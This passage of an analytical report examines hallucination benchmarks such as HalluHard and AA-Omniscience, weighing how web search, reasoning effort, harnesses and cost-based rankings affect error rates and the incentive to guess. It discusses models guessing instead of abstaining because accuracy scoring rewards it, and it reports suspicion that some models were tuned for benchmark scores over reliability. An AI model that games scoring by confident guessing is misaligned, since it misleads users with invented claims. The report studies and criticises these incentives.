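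Search can also help a model answer more questions correctly instead of withholding answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA. In the four-model experiment, GPT-5 got 49% without the check. Since about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, 95.1% is close to the highest possible score. A developer competing on a test like this has a strong incentive to use search if the rules allow it. AA-Omniscience allows no tools, so better search can't improve a model's position there.

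A search tool doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. They got three different wrong answers, including an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Apparently none of the three models had searched the web, either because search was unavailable or because they didn't use it. A search would probably have cost very little, and a model that found nothing could still have abstained.

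### Web search in longer conversations

HalluHard tests whether search still helps when the answer is longer than a name or a date. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model writes two follow-up questions based on the replies, so every conversation has three turns. The prompts include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

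Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that neither the model's training nor the documents in its context support. Outsiders can't inspect what a commercial model learned in training, so in practice they check the citations. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, is cited with the wrong details, or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

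This definition differs from the one used for SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. A true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination, while a false statement copied faithfully from an unreliable source may not. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model's statements are false.

In programming, where citations are rare, a whole reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The average across the four subjects therefore combines a percentage of claims in three subjects with a percentage of replies in programming. The table shows these percentages for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

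| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Nearly all of Claude's improvement came from research and medicine. Claude's rate in programming rose by 3.3 points and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose by 2.1, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Fan and colleagues judged at most 1,500 claims per model in each of research, medicine and law, and 600 replies per model in programming.

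Search helped models cite real sources more than it helped them represent those sources correctly. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude's unsupported claims fell much less than its faulty references. That is true proportionally, but unsupported claims fell by more percentage points.

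Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because they look in different places. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDF files that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. A model that sees only a paper's title and a short extract can cite it correctly and still invent the paper's findings. Reading the full text would use more tokens and might lead the model to drop a claim, and a benchmark that checks only a short final answer gives no credit for that.

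The judging software did read full texts. It could run up to five rounds of searches for each claim, downloading web pages and PDFs, and it cost about a third as much as using an OpenAI model with web search for the same job. It agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, not far below the 92.5% agreement between the two annotators. That comparison used only about 120 claims, all on research questions, so the rates could be off by several points. But it shows that an automated system can check most claims against their sources reasonably well, and a developer could run a similar check before the user sees the answer.

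Catching an error early would also prevent some later ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later turns, because its earlier replies remain in its input. Programming was an exception, with fewer errors in later turns, probably because the questions became narrower.

HalluHard's scoring doesn't reward guessing. It divides by the number of claims that can be checked, so a reply without any claims doesn't affect the hallucination rate. A model that left out every doubtful statement would get a lower rate, although its answers might be less useful. Sampling up to five claims from each reply makes long and short answers more comparable, but it doesn't measure what a reply leaves out.

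### When more reasoning helps

Turning on reasoning reduced the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek's models, the rate was about the same without reasoning (75.8%) as with it (76.8%). Fan and colleagues also tested two models at different effort levels on the legal questions.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims judged | Different sources cited |
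|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

A little reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but further increases had no consistent effect. Claude's rate barely changed, but the extra reasoning produced more detailed replies with more claims. About 547 of Claude's judged claims were hallucinations at low effort, compared with about 651 at high effort, an increase of about a fifth. The true increase may be larger because the judge checked no more than five claims per reply. The project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives the same explanation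 for why stronger reasoning can increase the risk of hallucination.

*HalluWorld* (2026), which compares models' statements with a simulated world whose facts are fully known, also found a small benefit from reasoning. On its hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors 17.8% of the time in what appears to be its thinking mode and 19.5% of the time without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 17.9% and 20.0%. On some individual tasks, the thinking version did worse. OpenAI's o3, a much older model, had the lowest average error rate in the published ranking, at 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 17.1%.

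Reasoning can also change how often a model abstains. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, including little-known artworks and research papers that don't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented items than on the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper, which makes a guess seem worthwhile, and they cite Kalai and colleagues' account of the incentive to guess. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained more, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's model abstained less. This mixed result complicates *AbstentionBench*'s earlier finding that reasoning models abstain less than the models they were built from.

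On closed-book questions, where a model can't look anything up, extra effort can also turn abstentions into guesses. Moving GPT-5 mini from medium to high effort on AA-Omniscience added two right answers and eight wrong ones per 100 questions. The high setting would therefore rank higher on accuracy, but it would fall behind the medium one if each wrong answer lost more than a quarter of a point. With GPT-5.2, going from medium to extra-high effort added six right answers and seven wrong ones.

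Claude Opus 5.5 shows the opposite pattern in the November 2026 ranking. Its accuracy was 66% at extra-high effort and no higher at maximum effort, since the maximum setting wasn't among the top three for accuracy. But the maximum setting came second on net score with 48, while the extra-high setting scored at most 46. This implies that the model answered at most about 18% of questions wrong at maximum effort and at least about 20% wrong at extra-high effort. The additional reasoning seems to have helped the model avoid errors, which an accuracy ranking would not have rewarded.

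### Scores at settings that users may not get

A developer can choose how much computation to use for a published score and how much to give customers by default. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra reported each model's best result across effort settings. Reporting results this way gives a developer a reason to offer at least one setting that uses a lot of computation. A customer who keeps the default setting may get performance that differs from the published score.

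On the legal questions in HalluHard, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 33.5% at medium effort, its default, and 25.7% at high effort. A user on the default setting therefore got about 30% more unsupported claims than the model's best result would suggest. But low effort also did better than the default, at 28.8%, so more reasoning didn't reliably reduce errors. Some of this unevenness is probably noise, because claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. Claude Opus 4.5, whose default was high effort, had almost the same rate at every setting.

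Chatbots may also adjust automatically how long they reason. A University of Hong Kong comparison of hallucination control ranked GPT-5 first in Thinking mode and second in Auto mode. These models are now old, but the ranking shows that one model name can cover products that differ in reliability.

The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, can matter even more than the effort setting. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from earlier steps. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9%, on the same day, with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The higher score is real, but a customer can expect similar performance only with similar software, and it would be unfair to compare that score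 with another company's score from the standard harness.

Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reported a similar result for Claude Opus 4.5. The model did far better on CORE-Bench with software based on Anthropic's Claude Code than with the harness the researchers had been using. After also correcting some grading errors by hand, the researchers declared the benchmark solved. Benchmark scores can therefore understate what a model could do with better software, as well as overstate what most customers will get.

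Neither kind of gap shows that a developer has skimped on accuracy. A person asking for a recipe may be happy with a fast, cheap answer, and using maximum effort for every question would waste a lot of computation. But customers can't tell from the launch score how often the cheaper setting will be wrong.

### Rankings that include the cost

Some rankings now include the cost of each result. Artificial Analysis plots the AA-Omniscience net score against the average cost per question and draws a line through the models that no other model beats on both. A model can reach the line by scoring higher or by costing less. Artificial Analysis also lists effort settings separately, so a buyer can see whether the maximum setting is worth the price.

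Princeton's leaderboard covers nine benchmarks for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. On AssistantBench, which tests how well agents find information on the web, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% at a cost of $15.15, and its successor GPT-5 scored 35.2% at about $41, both at medium effort. GPT-5 cost about three times as much per point of accuracy. Sayash Kapoor, who works on the leaderboard, reported a similar result on ScienceAgentBench, where o3 came first and cost less than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

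But o3 also guessed more often than GPT-5 and was right less often when it did answer. Peter Kirgis found this when he examined the AssistantBench results after OpenAI published its argument about guessing, and his post appears in *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*. The pattern is the same as with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, except that here the models could search the web. Even with search, they still had to choose between guessing and abstaining, and the ranking by accuracy put o3 first.

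If o3 attempted every task and GPT-5 attempted four in five, and the scores are treated as shares of tasks solved, o3 would have been wrong on 61.2% of all tasks and GPT-5 on 44.8%. A penalty of only about 0.22 points per error would then put GPT-5 ahead. Adding cost to the accuracy ranking instead makes o3's lead look larger.

Cost per correct answer, the figure that Hugging Face lists for the search service, has the same bias. The model in the 100-question example gets 64 right if it guesses and 60 if it abstains when unsure. If each question costs half a cent, 1,000 correct answers cost $7.81 with guessing and $8.33 with abstaining. Guessing looks 6% cheaper because of the lucky guesses, and the figure leaves out the cost of the 36 wrong answers. A buyer who had to correct those errors would soon spend more than the difference.

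Reporting cost therefore helps buyers avoid paying for computation that achieves little, but it doesn't correct the incentive to guess. It could even weaken the incentive to check answers. A model that makes three calls and then abstains gets no credit, so it looks worse on both accuracy and cost than one that guesses right away. A chart of net score against cost would at least show a gain in score, and buyers could judge whether the gain was worth the money.

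A benchmark can also make checking worthwhile by rejecting work that contains an invented claim. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark developed by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The benchmark has 120 private tasks, and the current version compares every piece of work with the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

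That rule strongly favours accuracy in details. If a legal memo contains 40 important statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being invented, only about 67% of such memos would have no invented statements. If extra checking reduced the chance to 0.1%, about 96% would have none. A developer competing on this benchmark could gain far more from checking sources than the small change in the error rate per statement suggests.

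### Wei Xing's objection

Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't be enough to stop companies from selling models that guess. In his view, people would leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know", and the computation needed to estimate uncertainty costs too much for a consumer product.

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues supports the first part of his argument, since participants rated refusals well below false answers. But a low rating for one reply in a study doesn't show that a person would stop using the product. Companies could measure this by giving some users a version that abstains more and comparing how many users of each version stay, but such results are not public.

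GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions on SimpleQA. Users wouldn't tolerate that rate in daily use, but SimpleQA's questions are hard by design, and most everyday requests are easier or don't ask for a fact at all. Web search would reduce the need to abstain further. GPT-5 with search answered more than 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so if it had abstained on all the others, it would have declined fewer than 5%.

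Later models provide some evidence against Xing's prediction. Google's two Gemini 4 models led Arena's human vote in November 2026 even though they readily abstained on AA-Omniscience, but the vote doesn't measure how many customers they kept.

The argument about cost is stronger for checks that run on every question. Someone who asks 20 questions a day asks about 600 a month, and at 2.1 cents each the consistency check would add about $13 a month. That would take up most of a $20 subscription, and a free service would have to recover it from advertising or paying customers. The estimate uses the prices that Kalai and colleagues paid as customers, so a developer's costs are presumably lower, but the check would still triple the number of calls.

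If a company checked only one question in ten, choosing those with factual answers and serious consequences, such as a question about a drug dose rather than a film title, the extra cost would fall to about $1.30 a month. Choosing the right questions isn't free or perfectly reliable. Searching the web for every question, at half a cent each, would cost about $3 a month.

Abstention doesn't always require additional computation. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions with a single call each, and *TruthRL* used a three-level reward to train models to abstain. That training is done once, and a model that abstains early may even use fewer tokens than one that reasons its way to a guess. Xing's objection therefore applies only to some methods of estimating uncertainty. The methods that need little extra computation depend on the model detecting gaps in its own knowledge, which it did only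 imperfectly in the earlier experiments.

### Have developers cut reasoning or search to look better?

There is no direct evidence that a developer has reduced reasoning or search to show progress on a benchmark. Such evidence might be an internal comparison in which a team found that a check reduced false answers but dropped it because accuracy fell, or a developer's account of shortening a model's reasoning to improve its place on a cost chart. The technical reports described earlier show teams choosing data and checkpoints by score, but none describes a decision of this kind.

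The Decoder notes that two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 Thinking, did badly on HalluHard, with average hallucination rates of 80.1% and 77.1%, although they usually compete with the leading models on other benchmarks. It says this raises the suspicion that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores instead of reliability. That is possible, but the models may know less about obscure subjects. GPT-5-mini had a similar rate, at 75.9%, and GPT-5-nano did worse than either Chinese model. Both Chinese models were running in their reasoning modes, so the result doesn't suggest that their developers had cut back on reasoning.

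Most published evidence suggests that benchmark competition encourages developers to spend more on reasoning and search. Developers report results at high reasoning effort and build harnesses that help their models use more context, and search raises accuracy on benchmarks that allow it. Competition is most likely to discourage spending on checks that withhold doubtful answers, because these checks raise the cost and lower the accuracy score. But even without a leaderboard, a company might leave them out to reduce its computing bill or avoid making users wait.
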